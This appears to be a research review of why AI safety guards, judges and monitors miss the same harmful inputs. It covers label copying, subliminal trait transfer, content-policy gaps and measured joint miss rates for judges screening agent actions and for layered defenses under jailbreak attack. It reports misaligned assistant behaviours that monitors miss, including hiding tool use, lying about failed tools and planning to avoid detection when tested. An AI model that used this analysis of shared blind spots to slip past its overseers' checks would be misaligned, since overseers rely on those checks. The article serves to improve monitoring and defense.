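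They tested the classifiers on ordinary pairs and on HANS, a test built to expose such shortcuts. If synthetic data reinforced the blind spot, the ordinary score would rise while the HANS score fell. This clearly happened for only one of the six classifiers, the one that had started with 20,000 examples. The classifier trained on the most original data also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, adding original data raised HANS scores more, or lowered them less, than adding synthetic data did.

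Their counts help explain the result. In the original data, 2,380 pairs had a second sentence whose words all appeared in the first, and about 90% of those pairs were labelled "follows". Such pairs were more than twice as common in the synthetic data, but the share labelled "follows" was only slightly higher, at about 92%. The writing model had mostly reproduced a pattern already present in the classifier's training data.

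Zhang and Pavlick also built a skewed set in which every "follows" pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. When classifiers were trained on this set, their accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails dropped towards zero. A blind spot can therefore pass through synthetic data if the data support the shortcut strongly enough, which ordinary synthetic data did not.

Unlike in label copying, the model was given each label and wrote text to match it, so it never had to judge the difficult pairs. If a teacher with the word-overlap habit had labelled existing sentences, it would have marked many of the difficult pairs "follows", and the result would have looked more like the skewed set. The student also had the same base model and earlier training data as the model that wrote the text, so it may have had few new bad habits to pick up.

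The negative result is therefore more reassuring about guards such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, whose training examples a model wrote to specification, than about guards such as WildGuard, which was trained largely on GPT-4's labels. The result also covers only one blind spot in one task.

### Earlier tests of shared data and shared models

The coverage of training data can cause classifiers to fail together even when their labels have nothing in common. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. They trained the classifiers either all on the same people's records or each on a separate group of people from the same dataset. They then divided the observed rate at which every classifier failed the same person by the rate expected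 if failures were independent.

Across three datasets and four types of classifier, this ratio was generally higher when the classifiers were trained on the same records than when they were trained on separate ones. Their individual error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. In some settings, however, classifiers trained on separate records had just as many joint failures, and the difference between the two conditions shrank as the training sets grew.

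Sharing a base model had a less predictable effect. Bommasani and colleagues tested classifiers that looked for earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers trained from scratch on those photographs failed together more than classifiers that started from CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of images and text. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the most joint failures from the classifiers that shared CLIP. They suggest that the classifiers trained from scratch learned the quirks of that one dataset, while CLIP's broader training protected the others from doing so. If so, training two guards on different data might reduce their joint failures more than using unrelated base models.

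How developers adapt a base model also matters. When Bommasani and colleagues froze CLIP and trained only a simple classifier on top, the resulting classifiers failed together more often than when they retrained the whole model. The same was true of language classifiers built on RoBERTa.

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reported a similar effect of training data. It compared pairs of models whose training differed by increasing amounts, from a new random start to a different dataset. The more their training differed, the more test examples only one of the two models got right, so they could correct each other more often.

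### Judges that favour their own students

Some teachers also write the answers that a student learns to imitate. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model judge favours students whose teacher is related to it. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate students on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the teachers as judges.

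Li and colleagues' score measures the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other student's teacher. The average is 50%, so the score is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than 50%. Li and colleagues varied how closely each judge was related to the teacher, using students built on Mistral 7B and taught by GPT-4o and Gemini.

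| How the judge is related to the teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o teaches, GPT-4 Turbo judges) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o teaches, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges) | 2.8% |

In the second row, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the training answers for a new student, which the original model then judged. The favouritism hardly weakened over the extra generation. A developer who checks only the immediate teacher could therefore miss an important connection between the student and its judge.

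The pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored close to zero, between −0.1% and 1.7%. This may mean neither judge favoured its own student. But the score depends on a difference between the judges, so it would also be near zero if both preferred the same kind of answer.

Style and format explain part of the favouritism. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82.4% of the time.

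These results are more relevant to how guards are tested than to what they miss. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "harmful" has little style for a judge to favour, and preferring certain answers is different from misjudging harm. In one test, Li and colleagues had the teachers choose the better of two existing answers instead of writing answers themselves, and the score dropped to 5.2%. The training method also changed, so the smaller effect may not be due to the teacher's role.

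### Hidden transfer through unrelated data

In the experiments so far, the training data contained a wrong label, a gap or a style that a person could in principle find. In subliminal learning, the data shows no visible sign of the trait being passed on. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes the original finding, by Cloud and colleagues, that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from unrelated data, such as number sequences, as long as the two share a base model. For example, a student trained on lists of numbers generated by a teacher that prefers owls comes to prefer owls too.

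Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the models' shared starting weights. Giving the teacher a preference changes its weights slightly. When a student that began with the same weights learns to imitate the teacher's output, even if that output is only numbers, its weights tend to move in the same direction, so it acquires the preference too. A model that began with different weights must change in different ways to imitate the same numbers, and those changes need not produce the preference.

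Several experiments support the condition that the teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions. Training on those answers raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from about 27% to as much as 60%. A student built on Nemotron, a different base model, reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

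But a trait can also pass, more weakly, between different model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training.

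Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between many kinds of small model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the animal than any control, and the probability that those students named it typically rose by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% of students beat every control, and the typical rise was 2.5 points.

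Tang and colleagues saw more transfer between different models when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs. The preference is less hidden in this signal, because the probabilities include those for animal names. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, the transfer almost disappeared when the team excluded those names from training.

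Building a guard on a different base model from its teacher's therefore protects it well, though not completely, against hidden transfer. Two models with the same brand name may also have different starting weights. Qwen3-235B, for instance, cannot have started from the same weights as the smaller Qwen3 models that developers turn into guards, because it is a different size.

A different base model gives no such protection against consistently wrong labels, which a classifier can learn whatever its initial weights. The students in the TikTok study were BERT-style classifiers with 110 million to 278 million parameters, very different from GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, but they still became stricter when the labels did.

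### How far the results apply to guards

None of these experiments trained guards on labels from different teachers and compared what the guards missed. The evidence for each form of inheritance comes from other tasks.

| Form of inheritance | Where experiments support it | What remains an inference for guards |
|---|---|---|
| Copying labels | Hostility in German comments: clearly for overall strictness, weakly for border control | That guards inherit particular misses from teachers such as GPT-4 |
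| Copying coverage | Predictions from personal records; sentence pairs with a deliberate skew | That ordinary synthetic data leave guards with the same gaps |
| Hidden transfer | Animal preferences and letter counting, mostly between models with the same base | That a teacher's leniency about harm can pass through unrelated examples |

Label copying is the most likely to apply to guards, because the TikTok task is itself a form of content moderation. However, the clearest blind spot in that task produced false alarms, and inherited misses would do more damage in a stack where any guard can block. Hakimi and colleagues also did not report whether two students of one teacher made errors on the same comments. Two students can be equally strict and still flag different harmless comments.

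To test this directly, researchers could use two teachers to label the same prompts, then train several guards with different base models on each teacher's labels. They could then count the misses shared by guards trained on the same teacher's labels and by guards trained on different teachers' labels.

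## Audits of what shared content policies leave out

Guards that follow one content policy can all miss a harm that it omits, however well they learned their labels.

Suppose a recipe website screens readers' comments with several guards that apply the same rules perfectly. The rules can still lead the guards to make the same errors in three ways. The simplest is that the rules have no category for a harm. If they ban insults and spam but don't mention food safety, every guard allows a comment that advises leaving cooked rice on the counter for two days.

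A category can also be too broad or too narrow. If "weapons" includes every blade, all the guards flag a question about sharpening a kitchen knife. If the rule against dangerous allergy advice names only peanuts, they all pass a claim that almond cake is safe for people with nut allergies.

A rule can ignore context that changes a comment's meaning. A ban on calling other readers evil flags "You're evil, I ate the whole cake", which most bakers would take as a compliment.

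The website can fix the rice and knife cases by rewriting its rules. The cake case is harder, because an exception for friendly comments works only if the guards can identify them.

A real guard may not apply its rules perfectly, so an auditor has to compare each judgment with the policy's text to see whether a mistake comes from the rules or from how the guard learned them.

### Slurs used by the people they target

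People sometimes use a slur about their own group with pride or affection, which linguists call reclaiming it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested how four guards handle reclaimed slurs: OpenAI's moderation model, WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. It also tested four general-purpose models and Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier.

The test contained 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and in about 59% of cases a majority called the use reclaimed. For guards that only flag or pass a text, Chance and Chang counted a flag as a judgment that the use was derogatory.

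The systems agreed poorly with the community's judgments, with kappa scores from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Almost all the scores for the n-word were negative. Labeling every use as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and no system beat that without extra instructions.

| Guard | What its policy covers | What it did with reclaimed uses |
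|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Content that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics such as race | Flagged the n-word and the anti-gay slur at high rates |
| ShieldGemma | Hate speech, with racial slurs named as an example; positive references to a group are allowed | Flagged too many |
| WildGuard | "Toxic language and hate speech", with no definition | Flagged all of them |
| OpenAI's moderation model | Content that expresses, incites or promotes hate or harassment | Often gave them raised scores for hate and harassment |

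Llama Guard 3's mistakes seem more likely to come from its labels, or from what it learned from them, than from its policy. As Chance and Chang point out, a community member who uses a reclaimed slur is not demeaning anyone, so a faithful reading of the policy would allow the post.

ShieldGemma's policy is a more plausible cause, because it names racial slurs without mentioning reclaimed ones. WildGuard's errors are impossible to trace this way, because its policy doesn't define the category and its output doesn't name the category a message falls under. Its developers also built it to screen requests to a chatbot, so a social media post is an unusual input for it.

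Chance and Chang then changed ShieldGemma's policy, which the model takes as input each time it runs, to state that reclaimed language is not a violation. The guard's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. If the missing exception had been the only problem, the probability should have fallen only for reclaimed uses. For the n-word the two drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the drop was larger for derogatory uses than for reclaimed ones.

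The guard's F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses still rose, from 0.45 to 0.64. It had been flagging too many posts, and most of the posts were reclaimed uses, so making it less strict overall corrected more errors than it caused. But a platform that made this change would also let through more real abuse. ShieldGemma's policy and its training both seem to be at fault, and rewriting the policy fixed only part of the problem.

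Some of the disagreement comes from how the test was set up. The community members judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, while the guards normally saw only the text, which often doesn't show who wrote it. Without that information, any guard would get some of these posts wrong, even if it applied the policy perfectly.

Chance and Chang do not report how often two guards made the same mistake on the same post. But WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use, so it also raised every false alarm that any other guard raised on these posts.

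### Rules from 150 published policies

An audit of one topic can't show which other harms a policy omits. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers more topics by drawing on other organisations' rules, from more than 150 official documents that include platform rules, workplace codes, guidance for lawyers and laws such as the EU AI Act. GPT-4o turned these into more than 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules.

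Models with little or no safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with matching examples on the same topic that obeyed it. The matching examples stop a guard from scoring well just by flagging sensitive words. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards on the resulting dataset of more than 100,000 examples, about half of them harmful.

The table below shows published F1 scores averaged across all 19 guards, on a scale of 0 to 100. A guard that flagged every example would score about 67 if half of them were harmful.

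| Source of the rules | Average F1 | Best guard's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 63 | 89 |
| Social media (messaging and posting) | 47 | 77 |
| Finance | 46 | 90 |
| Education | 39 | 80 |
| Law | 38 | 80 |
| Code generation | 35 | 64 |
| EU AI Act | 32 | 68 |

On code generation, no guard scored at least as high as it would have by flagging every example, and only one did on the rules from the EU AI Act. The guards did poorly mostly because they missed harmful examples. On social media rules, an average of 70% of the examples they flagged were harmful, but they caught only 48% of the harmful examples.

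Performance also varied within a single policy. On Instagram's rules, the guards averaged 71.5 for hate speech but only 27.3 for identity misrepresentation. Most developers include hate speech in their policies, so their guards have probably seen many examples of it.

Kang and colleagues judged every guard by rules that its developer may never have adopted, so a guard that correctly applied a narrower policy could still pass harmful examples and get a low score. This seems to have happened with ShieldGemma, whose policy has only four categories. Its larger version scored between 36 and 43 on the three groups of social media rules, but 1.9 on finance and 2.8 on law. Whether the guard followed its own policy would make little difference to a bank that relied on it.

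WildGuard scored 86.5 on finance and 76.4 on law, so not all guards share the gaps in ShieldGemma's policy. A company that paired ShieldGemma with WildGuard would probably catch far more financial harm than one that ran two guards that both used ShieldGemma's policy.

Gaps can also close over time. Across four versions of Llama Guard, the average score on Instagram's rules rose from 29.4 to 60.5, and the score for misinformation rose from 4.5 to 69.2. But the score for hate speech fell from 77.7 in the third version to 73.4 in the fourth, and the score on the EU AI Act fell from 47.8 in the second version to 5.3 in the fourth. A developer who updates a guard to cover new harms therefore needs to retest the old ones.

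GPT-4o organised the rules behind every example in the benchmark. One of the 19 guards also used GPT-4o, and it had the best score on all three groups of social media rules. That guard may simply be good at moderating social media, but it may also have benefited from judging content by categories that GPT-4o had drawn up.

### An "Other" box for labellers

Kang and colleagues looked for gaps by comparing guards with other people's rules. NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 project found gaps in its own policy by letting annotators choose "Other" instead of a listed category. NVIDIA turned their answers into nine further categories.

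On the recipe website, a labeller who saw the advice about rice would find no matching rule. An "Other" option would let the labeller mark the comment unsafe and write "food poisoning", instead of having to call it safe or force it into the wrong category. Similar notes from several labellers would show that the website needed a rule about food safety.

The nine categories that Aegis 2.0 gained this way include fraud, copyright violations, political misinformation and high-risk government decisions. Ghosh and colleagues describe them as sparse, so a check of the most common errors might not have revealed them.

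Naming the new categories in the guard's instructions had a mixed effect on its scores. Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions on the same examples with the same safe and unsafe labels. One version's instructions listed only the core categories, with everything else under "Other", and the other's also listed the nine new ones. The longer list raised the average F1 across four tests from 78.7 to 80.3. After the team added examples of refusals to the training data, the version with the shorter list scored slightly higher, at 81.3 against 80.8.

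"Other" may still have been useful despite this small difference. Most of its benefit may have come earlier, when annotators marked the uncategorised harms as unsafe. Both guards learned from those labels, whether or not the harms had names. The tests were also general, so a rare category had little effect on the average.

The method finds only harms that appear in the data and that an annotator recognises. It also does not settle how to treat doubtful cases. Annotators could mark an item "Needs Caution" when they lacked the context to judge it, and this was the majority label for 3,840 of 29,048 items. The team counted these items as safe in its experiments. A guard trained on those labels is trained to pass items that annotators were unsure about, and a developer who wanted a stricter guard would have to count them as unsafe instead.

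### Failures that safety training left out

A guard might catch an unlisted harm because the harm resembles a listed one. The minimum joint miss rate that a policy gap imposes depends on how often this happens. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how often it happens for gaps in training data.

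Developers have trained existing guards on so much safety data that it is hard to find a harm missing from it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on about 85,000 conversations and deliberately left out seven kinds of failure. They set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. The results below are for a guard built on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

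| Kind of conversation | Share of harmful examples caught |
|---|---|
| Familiar harms | 90.8% |
| Assistant tries to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery of the user's beliefs | 49.9% |
| Attempts to get around safety training | 46.3% |
| Assistant notices a test and plans to avoid detection | 37.1% |
| Assistant hides its use of a tool | 2.8% |
| Assistant lies about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% |
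| Assistant writes insecure code | 0.0% |

The guard caught an average of 31.3% of the content across the seven unfamiliar kinds of harm. The rate varied widely, apparently because controlling behaviour resembles familiar harms while insecure code does not. A developer therefore can't assume that a guard will catch a fixed share of the harms a policy leaves out.

Adding more guards trained on the same data did not help. Feng and colleagues combined five of them by taking the highest of their scores, and adjusted the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. The group caught an average of 29.5% of the unfamiliar kinds, slightly less than the single guard. The five guards' scores were highly correlated, as the theory predicts for guards with a common gap in their data.

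More varied training data helped with some kinds of failure. When the team trained guards on six of the seven kinds and tested them on the remaining one, the guards improved most on hidden tool use and on planning to avoid detection. Variety itself added little for most of the other kinds, where the guard trained on all six did about as well as a combination of separate guards, each trained on one kind.

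The team had more success by adding a detector that measures how far a conversation is from the training data. This raised the average catch rate for the unfamiliar kinds to 38.1%. But the detector reacts to anything unfamiliar, and the combination also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the detector's training data reduced that share to 7.6%.

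These guards were trained on a deliberately incomplete dataset, so commercial guards may do better on the same seven failures. The study tested the effect of missing examples, not missing rules. But the two often occur together because developers who generate data from a policy usually write examples for the categories it lists.

### Guards that read the policy each time

If a guard reads its policy every time it runs, the recipe website can add a missing category, such as food safety, by writing a sentence into the policy instead of retraining the guard. This works only if changing the policy changes the guard's judgments of the right messages. When ShieldGemma's policy gained an exception for reclaimed slurs, its judgments changed, but often for the wrong posts.

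*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this ability in four general-purpose models. Each model judged the same texts three times, under separate rules for offensive wording, harmful intent, and practical instructions for doing harm.

The audit needed a correct label for every text under every rule, but existing datasets usually give only one overall label. So GPT-4.1, which was not given the rules, scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as offensive words, approval of harm and step-by-step detail. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. For example, a text broke the rule on wording if its score for offensive words was above 2.

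The results below come from X-Sensitive, a collection of texts about subjects such as drugs, sex and self-harm. The models did well on the original overall labels but less well under each of three single rules. They flagged too much mild, joking or quoted language under the rule on wording, and missed implied hostility and practical instructions under the other two.

| Model | Harmful intent caught | Instructions caught | Correct overall under the instructions rule |
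|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 20% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 20% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 99% | 80% |

Few of these texts contained instructions, so Gemini and GPT-5.2 could miss most of the instructions and still classify almost all the texts correctly. Llama and Qwen caught nearly all the instructions but also flagged about a fifth of the other texts. All four models were given the same rule. Guards that share a policy can still behave differently because each also depends on how its model interprets the text.

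Scoring a guard model on one rule at a time can hide the fact that its answers don't depend on the rules. Suppose a recipe website has one rule against swearing and another against cruelty, and it receives three comments: one with friendly swearing, one that is polite but cruel, and one insult that contains a swear word. A guard that flags all three comments under both rules is right about two of the three for each rule, but it is right under both rules only for the last comment.

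Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the models' answers under pairs of rules. The models failed most clearly on intent and instructions, often giving the same answer under both rules even though the correct labels differed. The study's main weakness is that GPT-4.1's scores determined the labels. These labels matched the original human labels in an OpenAI dataset on 86% of texts for wording, 75% for intent and 70% for instructions. Some disagreement is natural because the human labels did not separate the three rules, but the GPT-4.1 labels for instructions are probably the least reliable.

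These were general-purpose models, and a guard trained specifically to follow policies could do better. Ghosh and colleagues gave their guard new rules on financial, legal and medical advice and on requests for sexual images, and it reached F1 scores between 69.9 and 89.5. After extra training on conversations in which a chatbot had to stick to an assigned topic, the scores rose to between 74.8 and 94.1. The extra training apparently made the guard better at following instructions in general.

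The advice rules were not entirely new, however. "Unauthorised advice" was one of the nine harms that annotators had found through "Other", so the guard had probably learned from examples of it. The comparison between the two guards also doesn't show how either would have performed without the new rules, so some of the guard's success may come from what it had learned about harm in general.

Feng and colleagues found that a written policy was also a poor substitute for safety training. They gave a constitution to a model trained to follow instructions but not specially trained for safety. At the same 1% rate of false alarms, it caught 50.1% of familiar harms and an average of 13.6% of the unfamiliar kinds, compared with 90.8% and 31.3% for the trained guard. It did better than the guard on hidden tool use, at 14.7% against 2.8%. The model occasionally gave harmless conversations harsh scores,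 so the team had to set a very lenient threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. Better scoring might improve its results.

*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, a guard built to handle unfamiliar policies. It comes from the games platform Roblox, which needs different rules for children and adults. Its developers trained it on more than 384,000 examples and kept each dataset's own categories so that the guard would learn to apply several policies. They also varied the order in which it had to give its reasoning, verdict and category.

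Some of the examples came from WildGuard's data, which GPT-4 had largely labelled, and from two other public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. A DeepSeek model wrote further prompts, and models from Mistral and DeepSeek labelled the results. The team compared these labels with GPT-4o's, which had missed about a tenth of the violations that human experts found. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the explanations used to train the guard to reason about a policy.

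Nandwana and colleagues report record results on several benchmarks, but one of these is BeaverTails, whose categories were in the guard's training data. Their own test contains 2,872 examples and covers many rules that other policies omit, but it has only two examples for the rule on paid random items in games and one for the rule on intellectual property. With so few examples for such rules, the test can't establish whether the guard applies its unusual rules well.

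If a guard takes its policy as input, adding a missing category to the policy can therefore close that gap immediately, but it doesn't change what the guard learned in training. The training data still influence how the guard interprets a word such as "demeaning", how much evidence it needs before flagging a doubtful message, and whether it recognizes an exception. Two such guards with different policies can still share a blind spot if they learned to interpret policies from the same teacher model.

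### Reasons to keep a common policy

Developers could avoid shared policy errors by each writing their own policy, but one drawback is that moderation would be less consistent. Chance and Chang found large differences between the systems they tested, and argue that whether a platform suppresses a reclaimed slur depends more on its supplier than on its stated rules. If the rule a platform enforces changes when it switches suppliers, users can't follow it.

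A public policy also makes it easier to hold developers to account. Llama Guard 3 uses a published standard from MLCommons, so Chance and Chang could argue that the guard broke one of its own rules. They could not make the same argument about WildGuard because the relevant category is undefined.

A shared policy also makes tests easier to compare. Kang and colleagues criticise benchmarks in which each organisation invents its own list of harms, because the lists often have little connection to the rules that companies and regulators use. If two guards follow different policies, a difference in their scores may only mean that one developer's definition of harm was closer to the test's. Under a common policy, the difference is better evidence about the guards themselves.

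A single policy can't suit every service, though. Nandwana and colleagues give the example of dating, which is an acceptable topic on a service for adults but not on one for children. A common policy therefore works better as a minimum, to which each developer adds local rules and an "Other" option for labellers. These additions can also create useful variety, but only if developers look for harms in different places. Developers who copy their extra categories from the same few published lists will mostly copy the same omissions. Kang and colleagues drew on more than 150 policies but acknowledge that most came from Western institutions and global platforms, so even their long list may omit harms that people elsewhere would consider obvious.

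## Measurements of guards and judges failing on the same inputs

The most direct way to learn whether two safeguards share blind spots is to run both on the same harmful inputs and count how many get past both. Researchers did this in two 2026 studies, one of safeguards that screen the actions of AI agents and the other of safeguards under attack. Safeguards often failed together in both studies, but neither study compared guards whose training sources were known.

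### Judges that screen an agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for example by running commands on a computer. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) compared five safeguards that check each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. One was a layer of 174 rules, each matching a text pattern typical of a dangerous action. The other four were judges, general-purpose chat models that Yang prompted to answer "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". The judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

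Yang ran all five on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them harmful enough that a safeguard should block them. Nobody rewrote the actions to get past the safeguards, so the results apply to ordinary dangerous actions, not to ones a determined attacker has disguised.

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (about 6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |
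| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) |

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 harmful actions, 29 of them the same (phi of about 0.43), so Opus caught only about half of what Haiku missed. The rules caught 52 of the 59 actions that Opus missed, even though they missed more than Opus overall. Misses were correlated in all six pairs of judges, but Yang detected no correlation in any of the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge.

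### How many layers a pair is worth

Yang converts these results into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of harmful actions if each had the stack's average miss rate. The average is the geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product of their miss rates.

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the miss rates)

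Two layers that miss actions independently score 2, because their joint miss rate is the square of the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. Two layers that miss exactly the same actions score 1.

For Haiku and Opus, the geometric mean is 10.5%:

ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = (−2.96) / (−2.25) = 1.32

For the rules and Opus, the geometric mean is √(0.134 × 0.105), or 11.9%:

ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = (−4.38) / (−2.13) = 2.06

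A second judge adds about a third of an independent layer, while the rules add a whole one. The 0.06 above 2 isn't meaningful, because one more joint miss would have brought the score just below 2.

The two invented students of one teacher, which each missed 9.25% of harmful inputs and jointly missed 4.3%, also score 1.32. The match with Haiku and Opus is a coincidence, but it shows that the measure can't distinguish overlap caused by a common teacher from overlap caused by inputs that are hard for both, or by something else.

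Unequal miss rates also raise the score. In the earlier example, guard A misses 10% of harmful inputs, including all of the 2% that guard B misses. That pair scores 1.26 even though A adds no protection. Yang therefore reports each pair's actual score alongside the lowest score it could have had.

The six pairs of judges scored between 1.21 and 1.57, and the four pairs that combined rules with a judge scored between 1.80 and 2.13. The three Claude judges together scored 1.47, so they gave less protection than two independent judges of similar accuracy would.

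Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a different measure for judges that vote. It gives the number of independent judges whose average verdict would be as stable as that of the whole panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi)

Here k is the number of judges. Kohli's nine judges had an average phi of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the confusions on those items came from judges answering "contradiction" too readily, so the judges shared at least one recognisable tendency. Kohli's measure suits a panel that decides by majority vote. For a stack in which any one layer can block, Yang's is more suitable.

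### Limits of Yang's results

A "review" verdict sends the action to a person, and the figures above count it as a catch. That is reasonable only if someone is available to review it. GPT-5.5 gave this verdict for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if "review" counts as a catch and 9.8% if it counts as a miss. Changing how "review" was counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Anyone testing Qwen3Guard has to make the same choice about its "controversial" label.

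One of the five conclusions was that a judge from another company helps, but Yang now concludes that changing companies brought no clear gain, which agrees with the résumé study by Kim and colleagues. Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge scored between 1.40 and 1.57, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. That gap halved when "review" counted as a miss, and the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model version. Yang then added a DeepSeek judge, with full records, on two of the three sets of actions. Pairs that included it scored between 1.31 and 1.43.

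Changing a judge's version greatly affected its accuracy but had little effect on the correlations. Sonnet 5 missed 95 harmful actions and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. With "review" counted as a miss, phi for pairs of judges ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 in the main test and from 0.34 to 0.58 when Yang repeated it with the older Claude versions. Versions can also change without notice. Yang requested Opus 5, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, and the switch was usually visible only in the log. Neither version's misses were clearly correlated with those of the rules.

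Some joint misses come from actions that would be hard for any judge. To estimate how many, Yang rated each action's difficulty for a given pair by the share of other layers that missed it, then calculated how much of the pair's excess joint misses (those beyond what independence predicts) these ratings explained. The ratings explained 53.9% of the excess when they came from the other two judges and 31.8% when the rules were added. With "review" counted as a miss, the figures were 61.8% and 48.1%. The rules' misses are a poor guide to what judges find hard, so adding them makes the ratings less accurate. Haiku and Opus had about 23 excess joint misses. If they are a typical pair, difficulty explains about 7 to 12 of them.

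Even the lower figure could be too high, because a blind spot shared by all the judges would count as difficulty. This happened when Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), a study of commercial prediction systems, makes the similar point that every system may fail on a speech recording because it is noisy or because their training data have similar gaps.

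The rules are independent of the judges, but they are not a good safeguard everywhere. The default rules did not target cloud services, databases and similar systems, and they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%) in a set involving those systems. They missed about 6% on the other two sets, but their developers had tuned them on one of those sets and patched them after failures on the other. Even if two layers are fully independent, one that misses half of all harmful actions will let through about half of what the other layer misses.

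Yang also tried adding rules for cloud services. With "review" counted as a miss, the new rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A developer who tested the rule layer alone would have measured a 20% drop in misses, even though a stack of the rules and three judges would have let through the same actions as before.

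Failing to detect a correlation does not establish independence. Yang tested for independence by checking whether each pair's odds ratio was between one half and two. This ratio compares the odds that one layer misses an action when the other misses it with the odds when the other catches it. None of the four pairs passed. The rules and Opus had only seven joint misses, so their true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, every layer missed most cases, and the overlap in misses between the rules and a judge was about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

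### Seven safeguards under attack

When an attacker chooses the inputs, safeguards' failures can be correlated even if the safeguards have nothing in common. *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of seven safeguards around one protected model. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen measurable pairs, with phi between 0.30 and 0.75. The team attributed this to the protected model that all the safeguards shared. In a later version, Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated each attack three times with separate random starts and withdrew that explanation.

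Joint failure raises three separate questions: whether two safeguards fail on the same harmful requests when someone attacks each one separately, whether they fail on exactly the same prompt, and whether an attacker can get past the whole stack at once. The answers can differ, and only the last directly measures how well the stack protects the model.

To measure how much overlap separate attacks produce by themselves, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack repeatedly on Vicuna-7B, the main protected model, with no safeguard, using the same 100 harmful requests. It succeeded about 74% of the time, and the successes of any two runs had an average phi of 0.62, because some requests were easier than others to get the model to answer. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore seem to fail together, with a phi of about 0.62.

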